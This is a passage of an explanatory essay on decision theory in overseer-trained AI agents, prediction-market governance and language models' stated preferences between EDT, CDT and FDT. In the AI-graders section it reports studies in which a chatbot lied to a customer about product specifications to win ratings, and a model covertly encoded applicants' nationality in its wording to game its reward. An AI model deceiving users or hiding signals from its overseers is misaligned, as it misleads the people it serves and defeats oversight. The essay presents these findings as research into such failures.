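CDT agent: E[*R* | do(*a*)]

Oesterheld then asks whether the system as a whole pursues *U* as EDT recommends or as CDT recommends. The answer depends on what the overseer can see.

### Newcomb's problem with an overseer

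Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, *U* is the number of dollars the agent wins, and the overseer counts the money before scoring. The reward then equals the winnings whichever formula the overseer uses, because after counting the money the overseer learns nothing more about it from the agent's choice. The agent therefore faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

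Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and knows only which boxes the agent took. An EDT overseer gives a reward of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. The choice *causes* this reward, though not the contents of the box, so a CDT agent takes one box, as an EDT agent does. A CDT overseer who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. Either kind of agent then takes both boxes. The EDT agent still believes that one-boxers usually find a million dollars, but the million no longer affects its reward. The table assumes that CDT agents, like the CDT overseer, think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

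| Overseer sees | Agent | Overseer | Expected reward, one box | Expected reward, both boxes | System follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | EDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| The money | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| The money | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| The money | EDT | CDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the action | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
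| Only the action | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| Only the action | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the action | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |

The agent's decision theory determines the agent's choice in the top half of the table, and the overseer's determines it in the bottom half. Oesterheld proves that this pattern doesn't depend on the details of Newcomb's problem.

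### The proof

The proof relies on the law of total expectation, under which an agent's present estimate of a quantity equals the average of the estimates it might have after learning more, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent that has just taken one box expects $900,000. When it looks inside, its estimate will rise to $1,000,000 with probability 0.9 or fall to $0 with probability 0.1, so the weighted average is still $900,000.

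Consider an EDT agent with a CDT overseer. If the overseer sees the outcome, the observation *o* reveals so much about *U* that the action adds nothing. That is, E[*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*] and E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*, *e*] both equal E[*U* | *o*, *e*]. The agent's expected reward is then:

1. E[*R* | *a*] = Σ P(*o*, *e* | *a*) × E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*, *e*]. The agent averages the CDT overseer's reward over everything the overseer might learn.
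2. This equals Σ P(*o*, *e* | *a*) × E[*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*], because both of the overseer's formulas give E[*U* | *o*, *e*].
3. By the law of total expectation, this equals E[*U* | *a*].

The agent therefore ranks its actions as EDT does. If the same overseer sees only the action, *o* drops out and the calculation goes differently:

1. E[*R* | *a*] = Σ P(*e* | *a*) × E[*U* | do(*a*), *e*].
2. The overseer's extra information is independent of the agent's action, so P(*e* | *a*) equals P(*e*).
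3. Setting the action from outside doesn't change that information either, so P(*e*) equals P(*e* | do(*a*)), and the sum becomes Σ P(*e* | do(*a*)) × E[*U* | do(*a*), *e*].
4. This equals E[*U* | do(*a*)]. The law of total expectation applies again, because the probabilities that result from an intervention are still a probability distribution.

The agent uses EDT's formula throughout, yet it ends up ranking its actions as CDT does.

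The other rows have similar proofs. The proof is especially simple for a CDT agent whose overseer sees only the action. The action and the reward are connected only because the action causes the reward, so E[*R* | do(*a*)] equals E[*R* | *a*], and the agent chooses exactly as an EDT agent would.

### Overseers who see part of the outcome

Many real overseers will base rewards on both the action and some knowledge of its results. Oesterheld says that a designer who wants this needs to align the decision theories of the agent and the overseer, but doesn't work out what happens if they conflict.

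As a simple example, suppose the overseer sees the money with probability *k*, whatever the agent does, and otherwise sees only the action. For an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, one-boxing is worth 799,000 more than two-boxing when the overseer sees the money and 1,000 less when it doesn't, so the agent takes one box if *k* is above 1 in 800. For a CDT agent with an EDT overseer, one-boxing is worth 1,000 less when the overseer sees the money and 799,000 more when it doesn't, so the agent takes one box if *k* is below 799 in 800.

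One-boxing wins over nearly the whole range in both cases, because the gap between the options is much larger under EDT than under CDT. EDT doesn't have this advantage in every problem. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each theory favours its own choice by one point, so the threshold for *k* is one half.

### When to score

A designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer assign rewards before learning anything new about the world. Oesterheld infers from one of Christiano's comments that Christiano considers this crucial to his proposal. But Christiano's essay lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources the overseer could use when rating an action. If hindsight includes knowing how things turned out, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does.

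Early scoring makes the rewards less accurate, which Oesterheld thinks may slow the agent's learning. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT overseer who sees only the action gives a reward of 900,000 to every one-boxer, including the one in ten who found an empty box. This inaccuracy might help a learner by removing the effect of luck in individual rounds. The more serious risk is that the overseer's estimates may be wrong on average, with no outcomes to correct them. An EDT overseer who thought the predictor was no better than a coin toss would keep rewarding two-boxing indefinitely.

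A causal decision theorist who oversees an agent and has to score its actions without seeing the money must choose between estimating the winnings accurately and getting the agent to take both boxes. As noted earlier, both camps accept E[*U* | *a*] as the best estimate of what the agent won, once it has acted. If the overseer uses this estimate as the reward, one-boxing earns 900,000 and two-boxing earns 101,000, so the agent takes one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To make the agent take both boxes, the overseer has to use E[*U* | do(*a*)] instead. The reward is then 500,000 for one-boxing, which is 400,000 below the average winnings, and 501,000 for two-boxing, which is 400,000 above them.

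Oesterheld suggests that such an overseer might prefer the inaccurate rewards, since getting the agent to choose correctly is arguably the main goal. An evidential overseer doesn't face this conflict, because its best estimate also gives the agent the right incentive. A causal overseer could also avoid the conflict by waiting to see the money before giving the reward, but only if the agent already reasons by CDT. Learning algorithms may not produce such an agent, since they can learn to take one box from observed rewards if the predictor foresees each act.

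### Leaving the theory to reflection

In *Indirect decision theory*, another essay on Arbital, Christiano asks whether people need to choose a decision theory for an AI. A designer might define the utility of a possible world as how good they would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The AI would then look for the action with the highest expected utility, E[*U* | do(*a*)], and someone would have to specify what "do(*a*)" means. Christiano instead proposes defining *U*′(*a*) as how good the designer would judge the *action* to be after such reflection, and having the AI take the action with the highest expected *U*′(*a*). Decision theory becomes one of the questions the designer would settle while reflecting, and in the meantime the AI acts on its uncertain estimate of the answer.

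Oesterheld's proof helps show when this can work. If the verdict of reflection depends only on the action and on facts independent of that action, E[*U*′ | *a*] equals E[*U*′ | do(*a*)], so an AI would choose the same action by either formula. If the imagined reflection included learning what was in the opaque box, the formulas could differ again, and the AI would need its own decision theory.

The reflection must also take account of everything the AI knows. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and thinking time. But if the AI had a clue that the overseer lacked, it might pick the box it expected the overseer to prefer, even though it thought the diamond was in the other. Oesterheld rules this out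 by assuming that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

One objection to Christiano's proposal is that the AI still has to compute something before anyone has finished reflecting. Christiano concedes that a successful AI must be able to reason about quantities like E[*U* | do(*a*)], and that his proposal doesn't remove this algorithmic problem. The proposal is meant to avoid committing the AI to one definition of the quantity.

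Christiano also argues, in *Abstract approval-direction*, that a mistaken provisional theory would probably do little harm. If following the theory had recognisably repugnant consequences, the overseer would predictably disapprove of doing so. An error in the agent's internal calculations would matter only if it caused irreversible trouble while the agent was choosing a single action. His only example is extortion, where someone could threaten the component that manages the agent's memory by running many copies of it in settings that reward forgetting a critical fact. He thinks this is worth considering but not very worrying.

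Eliezer Yudkowsky is less confident that errors would be harmless, according to a comment by Christiano on Arbital. A system that learns to predict human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, using a notion of utility or of counterfactuals that differs from theirs. It could then do something irreversible, such as killing its users, because its theory recommended it. Christiano's argument is stronger if a person reviews each important action before it takes effect than if the AI only predicts the review, as Arthur does, because a wrong theory could distort the prediction meant to correct it.

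### AI graders

Language models now do some of this overseeing. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge model checks a response against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) and a program combines its verdicts into a reward. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that existing judges often evaluate responses only by reading them, and proposes a judge that can also use tools.

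Oesterheld's paper predates this kind of training, so applying its result here is an inference. When a grader scores a plan or advice before anyone acts on it, the score is based only on the action. If the model in training maximises its expected score, it should choose the action that the grader's decision theory recommends, even if its own theory recommends another. When a program instead runs the model's code and rewards the result, the reward is based on the outcome, so the model's own theory matters.

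A grader may implement a decision theory that nobody chose. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a grader that estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key, and fits two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. If the grader is calibrated, 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct, so its score is a conditional expectation. CDT and EDT agree about mathematics problems, because nothing there depends on a prediction of the answer. But a grader calibrated in the same way on the results of Newcomb-like choices would be an EDT overseer, with the accuracy that a CDT overseer has to give up.

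In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a grader that would probably favour CDT. They worry that people who rate a chatbot immediately after a conversation reward it for raising their hopes. In a simulated shop, they trained a chatbot on such immediate ratings, with a language model playing the customer as the grader. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. They then simulated what happened after the purchase and showed the grader the result before it rated the chatbot. With this change, both satisfaction and utility rose.

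The evaluator here sees a simulated outcome, which gives it no information about the real world beyond what the simulator already assumes. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot can't influence the simulated facts. A simulator for Newcomb's problem built on the same principle would fill the opaque box with the same probability whatever the agent chose. The average payoff for each choice would then equal the value CDT assigns to it, and an agent trained on those payoffs would have reason to take both boxes.

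*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method developed at Google DeepMind that is the closest modern relative of Christiano's proposal. Each action earns an immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action will help later, and training ignores the rewards of later steps. The overseer may be an AI, but its approval must not depend on the action's observed consequences. The method is meant to prevent agents from learning multi-step ways of cheating their reward. The experiments don't test decision theories, but they show how information about outcomes can get back into the approval.

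Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording, and MONA prevented this. But when the approval came from scoring a frozen model's decision on the rewritten application, the model again learned to signal nationality, by describing applicants more or less favourably.

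*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) arranges forms of approval on a spectrum and conjectures that safety declines along it, with approval based on simulated outcomes towards the less safe end. For a designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to prevail, a form's place on this spectrum matters less than whether the overseer sees any real outcomes. If the outcomes are simulated, whoever builds the simulator still chooses the decision theory.

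Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training on approval can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer would not recognise. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

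### Limits of the model

Oesterheld's result concerns a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either CDT or EDT. A language model in training makes many decisions, learns from the rewards as it goes, and may follow neither theory. Oesterheld leaves sequences of decisions and the behaviour of learning algorithms to later work. The proofs also require the agent and the overseer to calculate expected utilities, since the law of total expectation may not apply otherwise. The result doesn't cover an overseer who rewards honesty regardless of its consequences.

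The model also omits the link between copies of a program, which ordinary causal graphs can't represent. Oesterheld expects the result to hold in graphs that include such links. But an AI grader raises a further difficulty, because it may be a copy of the agent it scores. The proof for overseers who see only the action assumes that the action is no evidence about the information on which the reward is based, and this may be false when the grader is a copy. In the extreme case, a grader awards one point if the agent makes the choice the grader would have made in its place. An EDT agent that knows the grader is an exact copy expects one point whatever it does, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either choice.

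## Decisions made by prediction markets

An organisation can make decisions by applying a fixed rule to the prices in a prediction market. The traders may have their own views about Newcomb's problem, but they only bet, so the organisation's decisions can match a decision theory that every trader rejects.

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if some event happens. If a ticket that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 30%. As the economist Robin Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he proposed in 1999 that such markets could advise on decisions, and soon named the idea "futarchy" when applied to government. A company's board could use it to decide whether to dismiss the chief executive:

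1. Traders bet on next year's share price in two markets, one for each option.
2. When betting closes, the board adopts the option whose tickets have the higher price.
3. Tickets for that option pay out next year's share price. The organiser cancels all bets on the other option and refunds the money.

Take a trader who pays *x* for a "dismiss" ticket and thinks the share price will be either $120 or $80:

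| Board's decision | Share price next year | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | $120 | 120 − *x* |
| Dismiss | $80 | 80 − *x* |
| Keep | Any | 0 |

The trader can ignore the last row, because the refund makes it worth nothing either way. The expected profit is therefore:

P(dismiss) × (E[share price | dismiss] − *x*)

This is zero when *x* equals E[share price | dismiss], so that is the fair price. A trader who accepts CDT arrives at the same figure if the purchase is too small to affect the board's decision, because the trader is choosing only whether to buy a ticket. But the board then picks the option with the highest expected outcome given that it is chosen, which is what EDT recommends. Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, described the markets as estimating "E(O|D)", the expected outcome given the decision.

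People treat such prices as advice. Marginal Revolution's *from prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) used how two prices moved together to estimate that a candidate named Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate assumes, as the post acknowledges, that the news behind those movements mainly changed the chance of Platner dropping out. If the same news hurt the party in some other way, the figure mixes the two effects.

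### A hidden common cause

Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an example in which the two kinds of expectation come apart. Voters must choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and want to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everyone knows what happens in each, but not which one is real:

| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
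|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-Un stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| A rival overthrows Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

Changing the winner would not change whether an attack happens in any of the seven states, so forcing either candidate's victory leaves the risk at 2 in 7, or 29%. But an attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so market prices imply a risk of 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins. Voters who follow the prices elect Bush, even though electing him does not lower the risk.

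A small change to the example makes the advice harmful. Suppose a Bush victory would itself add 5 percentage points to the risk. Electing Bush would then lead to a 34% risk, compared with 29% for Clinton. But the market prices the risk at 30% if Bush wins and 33% if Clinton wins, so following the market would still mean choosing Bush.

One commenter on the post observed that the gap disappears if everybody learns Kim's fate before the vote. The risk is then one half if Kim is still in power and zero if he isn't, whichever candidate wins, so Kim's fate screens off the election result from the attack. Organisers could imitate this by running a separate market for each possible value of the common cause, but ten yes-or-no causes would require 1,024 markets for each option, and traders may not agree on what the causes are.

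### Newcomb's problem

Oesterheld argued in a 2017 blog post that futarchy implements EDT, using Newcomb's problem as the test. Imagine that a city governed by futarchy has to take one box or both, and that the predictor has forecast its decision with 90% accuracy. Each ticket pays one ten-thousandth of the city's winnings, so it pays $100 if the city wins $1,000,000 and 10 cents if the city wins $1,000.

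A one-box ticket counts only if the city takes one box, and in those cases the opaque box is full 90% of the time, so the ticket's fair price is $90. A two-box ticket counts only if the city takes both boxes, when the opaque box is usually empty, so its fair price is $10.10. The one-box ticket has the higher price, so the city takes one box. This can happen even if every trader believes two-boxing is rational and would take both boxes if the choice were theirs, because a trader who bid $90 for a two-box ticket on those grounds would expect to lose about $80 whenever the bet counted.

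The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose one-box tickets are ahead shortly before closing, and the predictor has forecast one-boxing from the traders' usual behaviour but could not have foreseen a last-minute reversal. The opaque box is then probably full even if the city switches, and a two-box ticket is worth $90.10. Traders who see this will bid its price above that of the one-box ticket. The exploring agents discussed earlier also came to prefer two boxes by acting in ways the predictor could not foresee.

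### Whether it helps to let prices decide

The blogger Dynomight has argued against futarchy since 2022, mostly on statistical grounds. In the passages that Hanson quotes, Dynomight compares conditional prices to correlations in observational data, which do not show what an intervention would do. In one of Dynomight's thought experiments, coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip, while coin B is rigged to land the same way every time, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser flips the coin whose tickets have the higher price, and those tickets pay $1 if it lands heads.

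Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, with the nature of coin B made public 24 hours before closing. Well before then, traders correctly bid coin B far above coin A, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. After the disclosure, prices moved to reflect the true odds by the time the market closed.

Dynomight's second version removes this happy ending. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and anything else does nothing. The fair price of coin B works out as follows:

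- Half the time the market closes before the secret comes out. If B is ahead, the organiser flips it.
- The other half of the time the secret comes out first, and the organiser flips B only if it is the heads coin.
- The organiser therefore flips B in 50% + 29.5% = 79.5% of cases, and it lands heads in 59% of cases. A ticket is worth 59/79.5, or about 74 cents.

Coin A's ticket is worth 60 cents. If the market closes early, the organiser flips coin B, which is slightly worse. By the same arithmetic, B's ticket would be worth more than A's even if B had only a 43% chance of being the heads coin.

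Hanson accepts that these prices are biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when traders set prices, then information comes out, and then somebody decides. For the second version, he suggests holding a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the three options. In his Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, he says that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. He therefore recommends letting the market decide directly, or allowing the decision makers to trade, and announcing exactly when the decision will happen. Anders_H had also proposed a binding commitment to follow the prices.

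This seems right about the coins, which don't really distinguish EDT from CDT. An EDT agent who had to pick a coin immediately would know that the secret had not been revealed, and would pick coin A. The market goes wrong because its price for B averages over other occasions, when the choice would be better informed.

Newcomb's problem meets Hanson's conditions, because the city's decision depends only on the prices and no information arrives between the last trade and the decision. Yet the conditional values are still $90 and $10.10, while the causal values differ by 10 cents in the other direction. The predictor can be correlated with the decision without influencing it. Hanson's claim is therefore false as a general statement, but it is a good guide for policies that nobody has predicted, which probably covers most of what boards and governments do.

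Dynomight also argues that no payout rule can make traders bet according to their causal beliefs if low prices cancel the market. Two traders might agree on how likely the market is to go ahead and on what will happen if it does, but disagree about what the policy would have done in the cases where the market is cancelled. They would then disagree about the policy's average effect. But no bet's payout can depend on what the policy would have done in the cancelled cases, so both traders expect the same profit from every possible bet and have no reason to bet differently.

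### When the common cause is inside the market

According to a January 2026 argument that futarchy is parasitic on the organisation it governs, traders' own private knowledge can be the common cause even if prices alone decide.

Its main example is a proposal to build a huge, wasteful bronze bull at public expense as a monument to prosperity. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy is equally likely to be good, with a welfare index of 100, or bad, with an index of 60, and that the monument lowers the index by 2 either way. Traders have scattered clues about the economy, and they have come to expect that the market approves monuments in 90% of good times and 10% of bad times. Approval is then a sign of good times, so expected welfare is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 58 = 94 if the monument is approved and 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 if it is rejected. Approval leads by 30 points even though the monument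 only does harm. The expectation can sustain itself, because traders with good news about the economy profit by buying "approve" tickets, which makes approval more likely in good times.

The argument holds only if traders don't learn what the others know. If the final prices reveal everyone's clues, traders learn nothing new from approval. They then compare 98 with the monument to 100 without it in good times, and 58 to 60 in bad times, and reject it in both. The argument includes the concession that the bias is weakest when everybody is well informed about the economy, though that is also when a market has least to contribute. How much knowledge stays private until the market closes is an empirical question, and Hanson says he hopes to run laboratory experiments on how to choose from such prices.

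A single EDT agent has a defence here that a market may lack. As in the smoking lesion problem, an agent that can inspect its own reasons may find that they screen off its action from the outcome. An agent that felt confident about the economy would already have counted that confidence as evidence, so it would learn nothing more from building the monument. In a market, the reasons are spread over many traders, and no trader can inspect them all.

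### Choosing at random

Hanson suggests that a government could roll two dice and, if both show a one, decide the policy by coin toss. Prices for bets that count only in those cases would estimate causal effects, because a decision made by coin toss is not evidence about the economy. He also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have approved, which avoids adopting any policy at random.

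The monument example shows that the details of the scheme matter a great deal:

| Which bets count | Welfare if approved | Welfare if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All, and prices decide | 94 | 64 |
| All, with 5% of approvals overturned at random | 94 | 65.5 |
| As above, but "reject" bets count only after a random reversal | 94 | 96 |

Overturning some approvals barely changes the result if the comparison still includes ordinary rejections, as a commenter on Hanson's post suspected. The last row gives the right answer, a loss of 2 points, because the randomly overturned proposals come up in the same mix of good and bad times as the approved ones.

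However, bets that rarely count are open to manipulation. Under the dice scheme, a bet on a given option counts one time in 72. A contractor that overpays by $720,000 for tickets on its own bid therefore expects to lose only $10,000. If the government follows the prices the rest of the time, the contractor will probably win the contract.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) deals with the incentive to manipulate. In its example, a manager will hire one of two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that A would finish on time and an 80% chance that B would. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and that pays only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires the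 worse developer.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can always make honest forecasts the best ones if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts. The proof that this condition is necessary resembles Dynomight's argument. Two experts who differ only about an option that will never be chosen must expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can give each of them a strict reason to report honestly. To prove that the condition is sufficient, Chen and colleagues divide each score by the probability that the chosen option had of being chosen. If the manager hires A with probability 2%, the expert's reward for improving A's forecast is 50 times as large if A is hired, so its expected value is the same as if the manager were certain to hire A. The expert therefore gains nothing by steering the decision.

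The weighting also removes confounding if the final choice is a random draw with the stated probabilities. Suppose the government approves the monument with 90% probability in good times and 10% in bad times. Each approval in bad times then counts nine times as much as one in good times, so both states get equal weight. The comparison becomes 78 for approval against 80 for rejection.

This requires the decision maker to sometimes take an option that looks worse. The less often that happens, the more the organiser may have to pay out, and the worst-case loss grows without limit as the minimum probability approaches zero. If the largest unweighted payment for an option is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, the organiser has to choose that option at least 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues also doubt that anyone would believe the commitment, since a manager who has just learned which developer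 is faster will want to hire that one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast a proxy for the outcome instead, so that the decision maker can take the best option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as generally hard.

### Where the market's theory comes from

Randomising also changes what the city does in Newcomb's problem. Suppose bets count only when a coin toss settles the choice, and the predictor can foresee the city's usual decision but not the coin toss. If the city usually takes one box, a one-box ticket is worth $90 and a two-box ticket $90.10. If it usually takes both, they are worth $10 and $10.10. The two-box ticket is worth 10 cents more in both cases, so a city that follows these prices takes both boxes, as CDT recommends, and averages $101,000 instead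 of the $900,000 it would average by taking one. EDT recommends taking one box, so its supporters will not regard randomising as a remedy.

Even if the same people trade in both cities, the rule about which bets count determines whether each city takes one box. The traders' own decision theories don't determine it, and neither does any vote among them, as long as each trades too little to sway the decision. So one can't infer a group's decision theory from the theories of its members. A designer who builds a decision maker out of many forecasting programs may choose its decision theory without noticing, by writing the rule for refunds. Researchers already build such systems. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), for example, uses a decision market to train a group of learning agents.

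Two ways of aggregating can also favour the same decision theory but differ in how well they learn. The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use to build their inductive agents, like futarchy, generally makes the choices EDT recommends. But in the auction, a single hypothesis with enough wealth can get its recommendation tried even if all the others disagree. In futarchy, an option that most traders wrongly think is bad isn't chosen, and the organiser cancels every bet on it. The traders who bet against it lose no money, so nothing forces them to stop doing so the next time.

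## What language models say they would choose

A programmer can read an explicit decision rule in an agent's code, and a mathematician can sometimes prove which theory a market or a Q-learner will end up matching. Neither method works well for a large language model such as Claude or GPT. It first learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including people's arguments about Newcomb's problem, and further training then changed how it answers in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers have instead asked language models what they would do, though the answers may not predict how the models act.

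### The questions

The main set of questions is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), which goes back to *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez, 2024). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, all multiple-choice. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority, and Cooper checked them independently.

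A capability question has an agreed right answer because it is about what a theory implies, not whether the theory is correct. For example, people who reject CDT can still agree that it recommends defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Attitude questions ask what the agent should do when the theories disagree. One uses XOR blackmail, in which an honest researcher demands money over a possible scandal, and asks whether the agent should pay. EDT recommends paying, while CDT and FDT recommend refusing. The scoring records whether an answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

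Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 75%. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, missing about eight of the 407 questions. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 100, the score rose from 58 to 97.

Cooper and colleagues include these scores in their Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well models reason about questions that no experiment or proof can settle. DTBench makes up 20% of the index. Another 60% measures how closely models' ratings of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk match those of human experts. The last 20% measures consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. The experts disagree somewhat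 in their ratings, so Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in judging arguments, since the best models now make few mistakes about what the decision theories imply.

The index leaves out the attitude questions, which have no agreed answers to score against.

### More capable models side with EDT

The 2024 paper found that models differed considerably in their attitudes, but that those with higher capability scores tended to choose EDT's answers. Anthropic has since found the same in its own Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) discusses the section of Claude Opus 4.7's system card that reports this result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a later repeat of the test on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards.

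The DTBench team has also compared developers. The figures below are correlations between a model's preference against CDT, measured by the attitude questions, and three other quantities. TextArena is a separate measure of general ability. For Anthropic, the release-date figure covers only its flagship models.

| Developer | DTBench capability score | TextArena score | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
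| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In a linear fit, the capability score accounts for 94% of the variation in attitude among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's (these are squared correlations). The correlation across all developers' models is 0.80, and it is still 0.78 without Anthropic's, so the pattern isn't unique to Claude.

The last column is a reason to read the first with caution, because release date predicts the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models as well as capability does. The newer models are almost always the more capable ones, so anything else that changed steadily at the company over those years, such as its choice of training text, would produce much the same correlation. Some of the difference between the developers may also come from how closely two measures of capability agree for their models. DTBench capability and TextArena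 scores correlate at 0.98 for Anthropic's models and 0.87 for OpenAI's, so it is less clear which OpenAI models are the capable ones.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which varied how much computation a single model spent on reasoning. The model's understanding of the theories and its agreement with EDT both rose with more computation. Its training was the same at every setting, so differences in training can't explain the rise. The effect is hard to see in the newest models, though. Their capability scores are already near the maximum, so extra reasoning hardly improves them, and the DTBench team's results were too noisy to conclude much from.

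A thesis at the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), found that language models supported EDT 84% of the time on average. It tested 15 models on 64 problems, generated by systematically varying the type of problem, the theme, the payoffs and other parameters. Each model answered each problem six times, for a total of 5,760 answers. Because the problems were new combinations, the models could not simply have repeated the standard answer to a famous puzzle.

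However, the same models answered 93.8% of the thesis's capability questions about EDT correctly and only 48.7% of those about CDT. A model that can't work out what CDT recommends can hardly choose it on principle, so some of the 84% may reflect ignorance of CDT. That explanation doesn't fit Fable 5, which makes almost no mistakes about either theory on DTBench.

### EDT or FDT?

"Agrees with EDT" may misdescribe what the newest models favour. EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of DTBench's attitude questions, so a model that followed FDT would also get a high EDT score. Members of the DTBench team explain in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the exceptions are a few problems, such as XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, where EDT disagrees with updateless theories. The smoking lesion is another obvious candidate, but the dataset has very few questions like it because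 defenders of EDT deny that their theory recommends abstaining in realistic versions. The team tentatively plans to add more questions that separate EDT from updateless theories.

When asked directly which theory is correct, the models don't usually name EDT. On an open-ended question of this kind in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. Fable often added that it preferred the wider family of theories associated with LessWrong, the web forum where FDT's supporters have developed many of their ideas. When Kimi K2.6 rejected CDT, it also mostly favoured FDT or updateless decision theory. When asked whether it endorses EDT, Opus 4.7 answers no.

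Anthropic looked for the same preference in Mythos 5's written reasoning on the attitude questions. At the highest effort setting, most transcripts mentioned FDT by name. In 102 of them, the model worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend:

- In 90 cases it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT and disagreed with CDT, and it always chose the answer that FDT and EDT shared.
- In 12 cases it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10 of them.

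FDT, as Mythos understood it, therefore matches 100 of the 102 answers, and EDT matches 92. Nobody has checked Mythos's readings of FDT, since the dataset has no expert labels for that theory. A model might also choose an answer first and then find a reason to attribute it to FDT. The 12 cases where the two theories disagree are still informative, because a model that simply followed EDT would have chosen differently in most of them.

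A preference for FDT, however, would explain few of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT. A member of the DTBench team reviewed 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT, after setting aside some that mix decision theory with other matters. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT give the same answer, and Opus at least sometimes gave a different one. Only two were cases where FDT and EDT clearly differ because FDT is updateless. Of the other two, one was unclear and one mentioned EDT by name. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem in which both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, and Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining.

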